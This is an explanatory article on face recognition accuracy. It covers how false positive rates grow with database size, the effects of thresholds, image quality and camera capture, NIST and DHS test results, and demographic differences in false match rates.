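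FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is close to N × FMR, so ten times as many faces means about ten times as many false positives. For an FMR of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Faces in the database | FPIR | Average false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | 99.999% | 12 |

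When the system returns everyone who scores above the threshold, ISO/IEC calls the average in the last column selectivity. It's useful alongside FPIR for large databases because FPIR can't rise above 100%, but the number of innocent people on the list keeps growing as the database grows.

The false positive rate also depends on how many people are in the database. NIST gives the example of a casino that enrols 500 known cheats and sets an FMR of one in a million, so one search in 2,000 gives a false positive. If 10,000 people visit each day, the casino gets five false alarms a day, and staff have to investigate each one. If one enrolled cheat turns up per week, staff face about 35 false alarms for every real one.

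The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the database grows. The required FMR is roughly the tolerable FPIR divided by N. An aircraft boarding gate with 300 enrolled passengers can hold FPIR to 0.3% with an FMR of one in 100,000. For a database of 12 million, the same FPIR requires an FMR of one in 4 billion.

A higher threshold also means more misses. In a simple model that ISO/IEC gives, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) equals the FNMR at the chosen threshold, if the system always gets a usable image. Suppose an employer wants an FPIR of 1% and is choosing between systems A and B. With 100 staff enrolled, the required FMR is one in 10,000, so A misses 7% of enrolled staff and B misses 2.9%. With 10,000 enrolled, the required FMR is one in a million, and A misses 25% while B misses 4%. A system that was accurate enough when the employer was small could therefore become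 too inaccurate to use as the staff grows, with no change to the software.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the N comparisons are independent, but they all use the same probe. Some probes may resemble many people, perhaps because the photograph is odd. In an extreme case, the average FMR could be one in a million, with all the false matches coming from 1% of probes. Those probes would have an FMR of one in 10,000. For searches of 12 million faces, the formula predicts a false positive almost every time, but only 1% of searches would produce any, and each of those would return about 1,200 wrong people.

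Dependence of this kind makes the formula overestimate the error rate. The formula can also underestimate it if the tester measured FMR on pairs less alike than those in the real database. ISO/IEC notes that false match rates for faces are sometimes much higher between people born in the same country, so an FMR from an international collection may be too low for a national one.

Then there is the question of how the software searches. The simplest method compares the probe with all N references and sorts the scores, and NIST says many developers use it. Others do something different:

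- Some adjust each score in the light of the other scores in the search. The score for a pair of photographs then depends on who else is in the database.
- Some arrange the templates in a graph, tree or index and follow it towards similar faces, without making all N comparisons. This can be much faster.

NIST warns that the formula will not work correctly for such algorithms. With some of them, FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows, but ISO/IEC expects FNIR to increase because similar-looking strangers push the right person out of the results.

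ISO/IEC includes measured curves for one face-recognition system at five database sizes, from 16,000 to 691,282, and finds the formula approximately true for that system at those sizes. But the standard lets testers use the formula as an approximation only if they have validated it against measured search errors, and NIST advises evaluating searches separately. The figure of almost 100% at 12 million is therefore a good warning about one method of searching at one FMR, but not a forecast for every product.

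One-to-one accuracy still has some value. By 2019, NIST required developers to show high one-to-one accuracy before entering its one-to-many test. In October 2026 it set a new minimum accuracy for entrants, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

### Ranked lists and automatic decisions

NIST tests searches both as automatic identification and as investigation. For automatic identification, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, NIST sets the threshold to limit the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.3% and counts a miss whenever the right person doesn't score above the threshold. NIST considers these results suitable for uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. The investigation results, which use no threshold, suit uses such as police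 work after a crime, where a human reviews the list of candidates.

Rank-one accuracy, the closed-set figure described earlier, is the share of searches that put the right person first. It leaves out searches for people who aren't in the database, which are the only searches used to calculate FPIR. A detective therefore can't use rank-one accuracy to judge how likely the top match is to be the right person.

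Suppose a police force searches for 1,000 faces with an algorithm whose rank-one accuracy is 99%. If 500 of these people are in the database, the algorithm puts 495 of them first. It also returns a stranger at the top of the list for each of the other 500, so about half of the top candidates are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 are in the database, rank-one accuracy is still 99%, but 99 top candidates are right and 901 are wrong.

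If the force now applies a threshold with an FPIR of 0.3% and an FNIR of 2%, the system returns the correct name for 98 of the 100 people who are in the database and a false positive for about three of the 900 who aren't. Nearly every name it returns is correct, but it misses one more person than before. In practice, a threshold can add many more misses, because the right person can rank first with a low score. NIST (2019) found that, in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. Rank-one accuracy counts those searches as successes, even though a system that acts automatically would miss them.

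Algorithms have improved since then, but the distinction remains. For a 2026 demonstration, Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of himself, using ten algorithms. Searches with several difficult photographs, including one with the head turned 90 degrees, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Among the harder photographs, one returned it in first place with a weak score, one returned it with only one algorithm, in 15th place, and one did not return it in the top 50. An investigator who reviewed 20 candidates could have found Grother in the first two of these cases, but an automatic system with a strict threshold would probably have missed both. The demonstration used photographs of only one man, so it does not provide an error rate.

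A search accuracy figure is hard to use when it is quoted without its threshold policy. According to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, NEC had the best result in April 2025, an error rate of 0.07% on 12 million mugshots. A buyer would need to know whether this was the share of people missing from the top of the list or the share who failed to clear a threshold. Clearing a threshold is a much more demanding test with 12 million faces enrolled.

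### The Rekognition dispute

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon argued publicly over the threshold used in a test of Rekognition, an image-analysis service with face search that Amazon was selling to police forces. In July the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the US Congress, using Rekognition's default settings. The service wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested, and people of colour were over-represented among those members.

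The default setting returned matches with a "confidence" of 80% or more. Amazon replied that this was fine for recognising objects such as chairs or hot dogs, but not for identifying people. It first said it advised police to use at least 95%, and then recommended 99%. In its own test, Amazon searched for members of Congress in a collection of more than 850,000 faces at the 99% setting and reported no misidentifications.

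Both percentages were similarity thresholds, not error rates, and NIST warns that similarity scores can't be read as probabilities of a match. The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, an FPIR of about 5.2%. If the formula holds for Rekognition, that implies an FMR of only about two in a million at the 80% setting. That rate might be low enough for unlocking a phone, but it was enough to produce the 28 false matches with 25,000 faces in the database. With 850,000 faces, it would have produced false matches for about five in six members.

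Amazon was therefore right that the threshold mattered a lot. Its own test was harder in one respect, because the database was over 30 times larger. But Amazon also replaced the arrest photographs with a collection used in academic research, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The ACLU had used the product's default threshold, as would any customer who didn't change the settings.

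Both sides argued only about false positives. A stricter setting also makes the system miss more people who are in the database, and neither side published the rate of these misses (FNIR) at 80% or 99%. A police force choosing between the settings would have needed both error rates, measured on the same database, and a decision about who would check the matches.

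## Lighting, pose and image quality

A face recognition system's error rates change with the photographs it is given, even if its threshold and the set of enrolled faces stay the same. A face lit from behind or turned away from the camera usually scores lower against the correct reference than a well-lit frontal face does.

### What a bad photograph does to the score

The neural network computes a template from pixels, so it can use only the detail that the camera recorded. The common defects remove that detail in different ways:

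- Under-exposure leaves the darker parts of a face almost black, with little difference between neighbouring pixels.
- Over-exposure turns the bright parts uniformly white, and no later adjustment can bring the lost detail back.
- Turning the head left or right (yaw) hides one side of the face, and nodding it up or down (pitch) changes the apparent shape. Tilting it towards a shoulder (roll) does less harm, because software can rotate the image.
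- Blur smears fine detail across neighbouring pixels.
- Low resolution means there were too few pixels on the face to begin with. Testers often measure this by the number of pixels between the eyes.

At a threshold of 0.60, one of the ten mated scores used earlier to build a DET plot fails. If blur lowers every score by 0.15, three fail, and the FNMR rises from 10% to 30% with the same algorithm and threshold.

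The same lamp or camera can affect some people more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples that raise false negatives. Poor lighting can under-expose people with dark skin or over-expose people with fair skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. A site could therefore have different false non-match rates for different groups because of where someone mounted the camera. (Differences in false match rates have other causes and arise even with excellent photographs.)

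### Experiments with degraded images

To find out how much harm a defect does, a tester can take good photographs and damage them by a known amount. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, described a preliminary NIST study of this kind. The NIST team blurred photographs artificially and divided the width of the blur by the distance between the eyes:

B = width of blur in pixels ÷ distance between the eyes in pixels

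Dividing the blur width by the distance between the eyes matters because the same blur does more damage to a small face. A blur 2 pixels wide gives a B of about 0.03 if the eyes are 69 pixels apart, and about 0.05 if they are 38 apart. NIST measures the width as the standard deviation of the blurring function. Yang compared four ranges of B, from almost zero up to 0.04, and found that the scores of mated pairs fell as B increased, as expected. This finding does not cover non-mated pairs.

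If bad photographs lowered the scores of non-mated pairs as well as mated pairs, the system would reject more rightful users but let in fewer strangers, which a cautious owner might consider a safe way to fail. In the ten-pair example, subtracting 0.15 from every non-mated score would cut the FMR from 10% to zero.

Grother's June 2026 talk gives evidence that very poor images can have the opposite effect. In one example, a 32 by 24 pixel image scored high against a 142 by 142 image of someone else. The smaller image has one four-hundredth as many pixels as a 640 by 480 photograph. Grother also charts an algorithm whose false match rate at a given threshold rises when the resolution is low. Another chart shows both error rates rising as the head turns further from the camera.

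The network turns any image into a template, even one unlike those it was trained on. When an image contains little information about identity, the template may instead reflect features such as blur or a side view, which photographs of two strangers can share. Grother advises keeping anomalous images out of the network. An owner who set the threshold for an FMR of one in a million on frontal photographs can't assume that the rate still holds for profiles or tiny faces.

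The risk grows in a database search. Police forces often search with stills from security cameras, which might be blurred or low in resolution. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) examined searches that compared such degraded probes with good enrolled photographs. Both blur and low resolution could significantly increase the false positive identification rate. Under these conditions, the accuracy gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people.

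### The capture envelope

Grother says that face search succeeds 100% of the time only under certain conditions. One is that the image stays within a "capture envelope", which sets limits on pose, lighting, blur, closed eyes, covered faces, distortion and damage from image compression.

The 100% figure applies only to photographs inside the envelope. Unless the envelope's limits are fixed in advance, someone could classify every failed photograph as outside it, and the figure could never be proved wrong. Grother's talk limits head angles to between 5 and 8 degrees, so a tester could collect photographs within those limits and count the misses. But it lists lighting without a number and gives the maximum age of the enrolled photograph only as "X years". The 100% figure is therefore best read as a summary of where the remaining errors come from, not as a measured success rate.

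Good algorithms can also match faces at angles far beyond the limits, although failure becomes more likely outside the envelope. In Grother's searches for the 2004 portrait, a photograph with the head pitched by 55 degrees succeeded, as did the one with the head turned by 90. An earlier version of the demonstration, with 15 algorithms from around 2023, succeeded with heads turned by 50 and 60 degrees, with sunglasses, and with a shadow across the face.

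A passport office can require applicants to keep their pose within 5 degrees of frontal, because it can reject a photograph and ask for another. The operator of a camera above a shop door can't do this, so a result measured within that limit would apply to few of the faces the camera records.

### One algorithm on six sets of photographs

NIST's one-to-one test shows more clearly how much the kind of photograph matters, because it runs the same algorithm on several kinds. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as of 19 October 2026 for the company's own algorithm, its best competitor's and the median developer's. The percentages below are false non-match rates.

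| Photographs compared | FMR | Neurotechnology | Best competitor | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Visa with border, yaw differing by 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
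| Border with kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The six tests don't all use the same FMR, so the top three rows of the table shouldn't be compared with the bottom three. At an FMR of one in a million, a large difference in head angle raises Neurotechnology's FNMR fivefold, from 0.19% to 0.96%. The median FNMR rises by about the same factor, but the best competitor's rises only from 0.14% to 0.24%. Evidently some developers have mostly solved the problem of large head angles, while others haven't.

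At an FMR of one in 100,000, Neurotechnology's FNMR is 17 times as high with kiosk photographs as with mugshots. A stricter FMR cannot lower the FNMR, so at one in a million the kiosk figure would be at least 3.78%, more than ten times the rate for pairs of border photographs. A salesperson could truthfully quote an FNMR of 0.19% from a NIST test to a buyer who wants an unattended kiosk, where about one in 26 comparisons of the same person would fail.

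We can't tell from the kiosk result which defect causes the trouble, because the image sets differ in many ways at once. Police take mugshots in controlled conditions, and the eyes are 113 pixels apart on average. Officers take border photographs with webcams, often in a hurry, and the eyes average 38 pixels apart. Strong background light sometimes leaves the border faces under-exposed, and some heads are tilted or partly out of the frame. Kiosks have no operator, and many of their photographs show the head at a considerable downward angle. Some cut off part of the face, and some include other people. The subjects differ too, since the mugshots are all of adults in the United States, while the border set covers more than 100 countries and includes children as young as 12.

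Only two rows come close to isolating one factor. One uses mugshots taken 12 or more years apart, a gap that raises the median from 0.44% to 0.61% but barely affects Neurotechnology's algorithm. The other, for head angle, uses pairs chosen by their difference in yaw. A traveller looking away from the webcam may also have been moving or badly lit, so yaw may not account for the whole increase.

### Lighting as a separate factor

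None of the six tests measures the effect of lighting separately. The border set mixes backlit faces with well-lit ones, so its FNMR is an average over both. NIST neither varies the lighting on purpose nor holds it fixed, which are two of ISO/IEC's four ways to handle a factor.

NIST does examine exposure in another programme. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023) tested software that detects specific defects in a photograph. It used 250 under-exposed and 250 over-exposed images, all made by altering ordinary photographs. The software had to measure the defect, so the results show how well it does that, not how often a recognition algorithm fails on a badly exposed face. A companion NIST test relates image quality to false non-matches, but it uses one overall quality score and, as Yang and colleagues note, does not distinguish between the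 factors behind that score.

Older tests measured the effect of lighting more directly. In the Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002, the best systems verified about 90% of people photographed in reasonably controlled indoor light but only about 50% of those photographed outdoors, both at a false accept rate of 1%. By the 2006 test, the best false reject rate for frontal photographs in controlled light had fallen to about 1%, at a stricter false accept rate of 0.1%. Uncontrolled light still made the error rate several times higher.

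Algorithms have improved greatly since 2002. *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities* (Vemury, 2022) reproduces a NIST chart of results for the developer ROC, then called Rank One Computing. At a false match rate of one in a million, ROC's false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to 0.4% in 2022. The best competitor's false non-match rate on border photographs was 0.28%, less than a hundredth of the outdoor error rate in 2002, at a false match rate 10,000 times stricter.

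The 2002 figure came from outdoor photographs, while the current webcam photographs show cooperating travellers at a border desk, so comparing the two mixes better algorithms with easier pictures. Bad lighting may no longer be much of a problem for the leading algorithms, but this comparison can't establish that. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) had separate DET plots for selfies and for "wild" images, a common name for photographs from uncontrolled settings. None of the six current tests uses either type, so they offer no direct successor to the 2002 outdoor figure.

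### Filtering out the bad photographs

A developer can also deal with bad photographs by refusing to compare them. Quality-assessment software scores each image, and the system rejects any that score too low. This is often sensible. In Yang's passport example, the software detects that the head is turned by 20 degrees and prompts the applicant to face forward. If the second photograph is good, the filter has prevented an error and delayed the applicant by a few seconds.

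In a test on stored photographs, nobody can retake a rejected image, so the filter only turns false non-matches into failures to acquire, as in the earlier border gate example.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* measures how well such filters identify the images that lead to false non-matches. NIST sets a threshold at which a group of 15 accurate recognition algorithms has an FNMR of 1%. It then discards the images that the quality software scored lowest and recalculates the FNMR. Software that identified exactly the images involved in false non-matches could bring the rate to zero by discarding 1% of all images.

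Real software does less well. Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment* reports that, in a 2022 round, discarding the worst 1% of images cut the FNMR to 0.59% with one of the most efficient algorithms. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports that, in August 2025, discarding the 5% of images its software rated lowest cut the rate to 0.30%, the best result in that test.

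Suppose a gate gets Daon's result on 10,000 rightful travellers:

| | No filter | Worst 5% discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs discarded | 0 | 500 |
| False non-matches | 100 | about 29 |
| FNMR | 1.0% | 0.30% |
| Travellers rejected, if nobody tries again | 100 | about 529 |
| FRR | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The FNMR falls by 70%, but the number of rejected travellers increases more than fivefold. Nearly 430 of the 500 discarded photographs would have matched. NIST says this type of mistake, in which the software calls a usable image poor, drives costs. The filter's value depends on how many of the 500 travellers succeed on a second attempt, which a test on stored images can't measure.

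Filters work best on the very worst images. The relative improvement is smaller when NIST starts from an FNMR of 5% instead of 0.5%, where the software has to find more of the failures. For kiosk photographs, which include more very poor ones, NIST discards 20%. With a filter that strict at a real kiosk, one traveller in five would be asked to pose again.

### Errors at the camera

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) technology rallies are scenario evaluations, so they include failures at the camera, which tests on stored photographs miss. The organisers run the images from each camera through matching algorithms, which lets them separate errors at the camera from errors in the comparison.

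*An Investigation of High-Throughput Biometric Systems* (Howard, Blanchard and colleagues, 2018) analysed the first rally, in which unstaffed systems had to process each person in less than 10 seconds on average. Failures to acquire were the main reason systems did not identify people. The designers had predicted matching errors fairly well but had not foreseen the acquisition failures.

*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) used 3,324 face images from the same rally, taken of 333 people by 11 capture devices. Every device failed to photograph some people, and if each should have supplied one image per person, about 9% of the expected 3,663 images were missing.

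The 2021 DHS Biometric Rally combined five cameras with ten algorithms and had 601 participants. Three quarters of the errors occurred during photo capture, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). On average, the systems correctly identified 95% of people without masks and 86% of people wearing them.

In 2022, DHS tested four cameras with ten algorithms on 575 volunteers, who walked through in small groups. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* names the camera as the major source of error. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that organisers attributed 97% of errors to the camera, and that capture errors were the majority in 36 of the 40 camera-algorithm combinations. The article also reports that the best combination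 identified 97.4% of people, short of the 99% goal, although most of the algorithms matched at least 99% of the images they received.

The camera's share of failures can rise from three quarters to 97% without cameras getting worse, because a better algorithm also raises it. Suppose a camera fails on 30 people in 1,000 and the algorithm fails on another 10. The camera's share is 75%. If a better algorithm fails on only one, the camera's share becomes 97%, though the camera still fails on the same 30 people. The tasks also changed, since masks make matching harder and groups make capture harder. All the rallies involved people moving quickly past unstaffed equipment, so the shares may be very different at a staffed passport desk.

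Vemury, who directs the DHS centre behind the rallies, said that acquisition problems often have more to do with factors like lighting than with image resolution. This is his judgement rather than a measured error rate for poor light, but the results by skin tone are consistent with it. In 2021 the systems correctly matched 93% of people with darker skin and 97% of people with lighter skin. In 2022 the figure for darker skin was 91.4% in groups of two and 88.8% in groups of four. The 2022 organisers found modest differences between demographic groups in matching and larger ones in acquisition, as one would expect if some cameras under-exposed darker faces. The best system in 2021 made no errors on people with darker skin, and nine of the 2022 combinations met the benchmark for every skin tone, so the gap was not inevitable.

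Even a perfect algorithm would have removed only about 3% of the errors in the 2022 results. The rest depended on the camera and the conditions in which it took the photographs, so a buyer would have gained very little from a more accurate algorithm.

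## Error rates by age, sex and region of birth

Good cameras and lighting prevent many false non-matches but do little to stop a system from matching two strangers with similar faces. NIST attributes differences in false non-match rates between demographic groups largely to photography, but large differences in false match rates remain even with excellent photographs.

### Why the two error rates differ between groups

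Under-exposed dark skin and badly angled cameras can raise a group's FNMR, and better photography can remove much of that difference.

According to NIST, false matches occur mainly because two people's faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even in pristine images. Similarity scores for pairs of strangers can also be higher in one group than in another. One possible cause is that the developer trained the network on too few faces from the higher-scoring group, so it learned less about how to tell them apart.

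Higher scores do harm because systems normally apply one threshold to everybody instead of raising it to match the scores. NIST notes that systems usually cannot adjust their configuration according to who is in the photograph.

Even a small shift in scores can change the FMR greatly, because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the non-mated scores. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is about four standard deviations above their average, which gives an FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. In a group whose scores are half a standard deviation higher, the FMR is about 1 in 4,500. If they are a full standard deviation higher, it is about 1 in 770, more than 40 times the intended rate.

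### NIST's 2019 study

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured demographic differences in error rates for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: mugshots, visa photographs, border-crossing photographs, and portraits from applications for immigration benefits. Only the mugshot records included race. For the other collections, they used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

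False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

In the high-quality application portraits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Rates were also higher for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

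Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This supports the training-data explanation, because if East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, these algorithms should have had high rates too. But Grother and colleagues did not train any algorithms or try to establish causes, so they could not say how much of the difference came from training data.

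False negative rates depended on the photographs used. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest rates. In the border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others, especially if they were older. This reversal is consistent with photography being the main cause, because police mugshot equipment, unlike the border webcams, is standardised to produce good images of people of all races. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the people in the two sets also differed, and the team warned that the mugshot result might reflect different gaps in time between the photographs. When the team compared one high-quality portrait with another, false negatives were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure.

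In one-to-many searches, most algorithms showed the same kind of differences between groups as in one-to-one comparisons, but algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks showed no detectable difference in false positive rates. Their false positive rates also changed little as the database grew. Unlike a one-to-one algorithm, a search algorithm can use the other enrolled faces to adjust its scores.

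Grother and colleagues criticised earlier research for setting a separate threshold for each group. Suppose that, at the threshold a system uses in practice, the FMR is 1 in 10,000 for men and 1 in 2,000 for women. To compare the groups at an equal FMR, a researcher has to raise the threshold for women until their rate also falls to 1 in 10,000. This removes the fivefold difference in false matches from the results and makes women's FNMR higher than it would be in the real system. Grother and colleagues discounted a study of 724 people partly for this reason and partly because it did not disclose how strangers were paired. They asked for both error rates for each group at the same threshold.

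They also refused to average the differences across algorithms, and compared doing so to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A system owner normally uses one algorithm and needs the results for that one.

### One nominal rate, many actual rates

The 2019 algorithms are now old, but NIST still publishes similar results for new ones. Grother's June 2026 talk includes a heat map for an algorithm from Innovatrics, which was among the most accurate developers in NIST's one-to-one test in March. The map covers men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries of birth. Each cell gives the FMR when photographs of men from one country are compared with photographs of men from the same country or another. The photographs are all well-controlled frontal portraits, and every cell uses the same threshold, with a nominal FMR of 0.00003.

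Grother labels five of the cells. They correspond to pairs of men born in the same country:

| Both men born in | FMR | Multiple of the nominal rate | Chance of a false positive among 1,000 such men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1.4 | 4% |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 9 | 24% |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 13 | 32% |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 21 | 46% |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 22 | 48% |

The last column shows the FPIR, calculated with the formula for independent comparisons, when a man is searched against a database of 1,000 other men from his country. An owner who assumed that the false match rate of 1 in 33,000 applied to every group would expect about 3% in every row.

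All five labelled rates are above the nominal one. An overall rate can be this much lower if it includes pairs from different parts of the world, which rarely match. In the cell for Ghana and Poland, for example, the FMR is at the bottom of the chart's scale, one in a million. But some pairs from distant countries match more often than pairs from the same country. A man born in Ghana and a man born in Haiti match about once in 4,600 comparisons, about five times as often as two men born in Poland.

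Young men are also one of the easier groups. A second NIST chart, for the same algorithm at the same threshold, adds women and other ages. It shows an FMR of about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. For Polish men aged 20 to 35 it shows 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 24,000 in the first chart, so estimates for a single group can evidently differ by half between NIST charts. The difference between these Polish men and the Nigerian women over 65 is much larger, a factor of about 220.

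Innovatrics is not an unusual case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's one-to-one table from March 2025. For the top-performing algorithm, the FMR ranged from about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65, a ratio of 358. Averages over the ten best algorithms were less extreme, because they compared broader groups:

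| Groups compared | Average ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

These differences can combine, which is why the most extreme ratio is much larger than any of the averages. A woman over 65 from West Africa, for example, is in the group with the higher error rate in all three rows.

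### Who is in the database

In a search, a group's false positive identification rate (FPIR) also depends on how many of its members are enrolled. NIST's December 2025 slides on one-to-many results give an example in which East Asian women's FPIR is about 200 times that of Eastern European women. NIST set the threshold to give Eastern European women an FPIR of 0.2%, which would put East Asian women at about 40%.

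The test database held about 350,000 people from four regions. It included 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman compared her with more than three times as many people of her own sex and region as a search for an Eastern European woman did. Most false matches occur within such groups. Dividing each FPIR by the number of people enrolled from the group gives a rough FMR for a single comparison, and this reduces the ratio between the two groups from 200 to about 60. Most of the difference therefore comes from the algorithm, and a factor of about three comes from the database.

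Database composition can also make a difference look smaller. In another NIST example, the FPIR of West African women is about 19 times that of Eastern European women, but for a single comparison the ratio is about 50. The FPIR ratio is lower because only 10,675 West African women were enrolled. It would have been much higher if the database had contained equal numbers from each group.

NIST uses a simplified example to show that a minority in the database can still get most of the false positives. Suppose a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women never match men. The approximate rates are then:

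FPIR for women = 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20%

FPIR for men = 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.8%

If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not enrolled, about 200 women and 8 men get false positives. The number of wrongly identified people depends on the algorithm, the database and how many people from each group the operator searches for.

This matters for the ACLU's test of Rekognition, in which people of colour were over-represented among the falsely matched members of Congress. Amazon suggested that the arrest photographs might have caused this, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If people of colour were over-represented in the database, members of colour would have had more chances of a false match even with an algorithm whose FMR was the same for every group. The ACLU reported only the results of searches, so its test could not distinguish this explanation from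 a difference in the algorithm's FMR between groups. A one-to-one test within each group would have distinguished them.

NIST warns that its one-to-many ratios do not apply to other databases. The ratios are useful for comparing algorithms on the database NIST used, and for showing that an algorithm's false positive identification rate (FPIR) is not the same for everyone.

### Which strangers to compare

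To measure the false match rate (FMR), a tester has to choose which pairs of different people to compare. Random pairing produces many easy comparisons, such as a young man from Poland with an old woman from Nigeria, which hardly any algorithm gets wrong. These comparisons lower the FMR.

Grother and colleagues cite a study by the Department of Homeland Security and the contractor SAIC, which used a leading commercial algorithm. The false match rate (FMR) was about 100 times as high for pairs of strangers of the same age, sex and race as for random pairs.

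A developer could advertise a much lower FMR merely by recruiting a more varied test crew. If a crew were divided equally between two sexes, five age groups and ten regions, it would contain 100 groups, and a random pair of strangers would come from the same group about 1% of the time. If false matches occurred only within groups, the FMR over random pairs would be one hundredth of the FMR over pairs from the same group. This is a simplification, because false matches also occur between neighbouring age groups and related regions.

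NIST (2019) repeated its measurements with progressively stricter pairing. It compared people first only with others of the same national origin, then only with those who were also of the same sex, and finally only with those who were also in the same age group. Even then, the people in a pair could differ in ways NIST had no record of, such as height and hair colour. In its current table of false match rates, NIST matches pairs on sex, age group and region of birth.

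Matched pairs usually measure security better. Someone who borrows a passport to get through a border gate will choose one belonging to a person of the same sex and roughly the same age. A phone thief in Warsaw and the phone's owner are both likely to be Polish. Random pairs suit a system whose users come from everywhere and whose impostors make no effort to choose a victim. Either figure can be correct, but a buyer can't compare two products if one developer used matched pairs and the other used random ones.

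Twins are the extreme case of two people who look alike. Grother charts the scores of identical twins, fraternal twins and ordinary pairs side by side, and NIST now separately tests whether algorithms can tell twins apart. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of people in the United States, and fraternal twins another 2.4%.

Identical twins have almost no effect on an FMR measured over random pairs. A city of a million people, 0.7% of them identical twins, has about 3,500 twin pairs among roughly 500 billion possible pairs. If an algorithm falsely matched every twin pair, that would add only 7 in a billion to the FMR, yet each of the 7,000 twins could unlock their sibling's phone. A very low FMR is therefore no evidence that a system can tell twins apart, and someone who needs protection from their own twin needs a separate test result.

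### Gender Shades and face recognition

Many discussions of bias in face recognition cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study tested commercial software that classifies a face as male or female, rather than face recognition software. It found that these classifiers performed much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

A gender classifier takes one photograph and chooses between categories its developer built in. It makes no mated or non-mated comparisons, so it has no FMR or FNMR. Its error rate can't predict how often a recognition system will match two strangers or reject a rightful user. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited *Gender Shades* and a similar study as evidence against recognition algorithms, and recommended that reports of bias state which kind of algorithm was tested.

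NIST's recognition tests do show that many algorithms have high false match rates for black women. But the results differ from those of *Gender Shades* in an important way, because black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshot test. The Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators had earlier found the same combination in four algorithms, which produced more false positives and fewer false negatives for African Americans than for white people. Generally higher similarity scores for African Americans would explain both differences.

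### Are the differences small in the best algorithms?

The industry usually responds to these findings by saying that good algorithms have small differences in error rates between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says that, among the algorithms in the 2019 study with detectable differences, higher overall accuracy means smaller differences. It also quotes an analysis pointing out that an algorithm can be highly accurate and still have different error rates for different groups.

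A low overall false non-match rate (FNMR) limits how high the rate can be for any sizeable group. If an algorithm's overall FNMR is 0.2%, a group that supplies a tenth of the comparisons can't have an FNMR above 2%, even if all the errors occur in that group. Grother and colleagues also found that inaccurate algorithms had larger differences in false negatives between groups.

The argument that more accurate algorithms have smaller demographic differences fails for false matches. NIST ranks algorithms by FNMR at the same overall FMR, so an algorithm can rank first however unevenly its false matches are spread across groups. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers' main incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce false negatives. In the March 2025 figures, the FMRs of the ten best algorithms were on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

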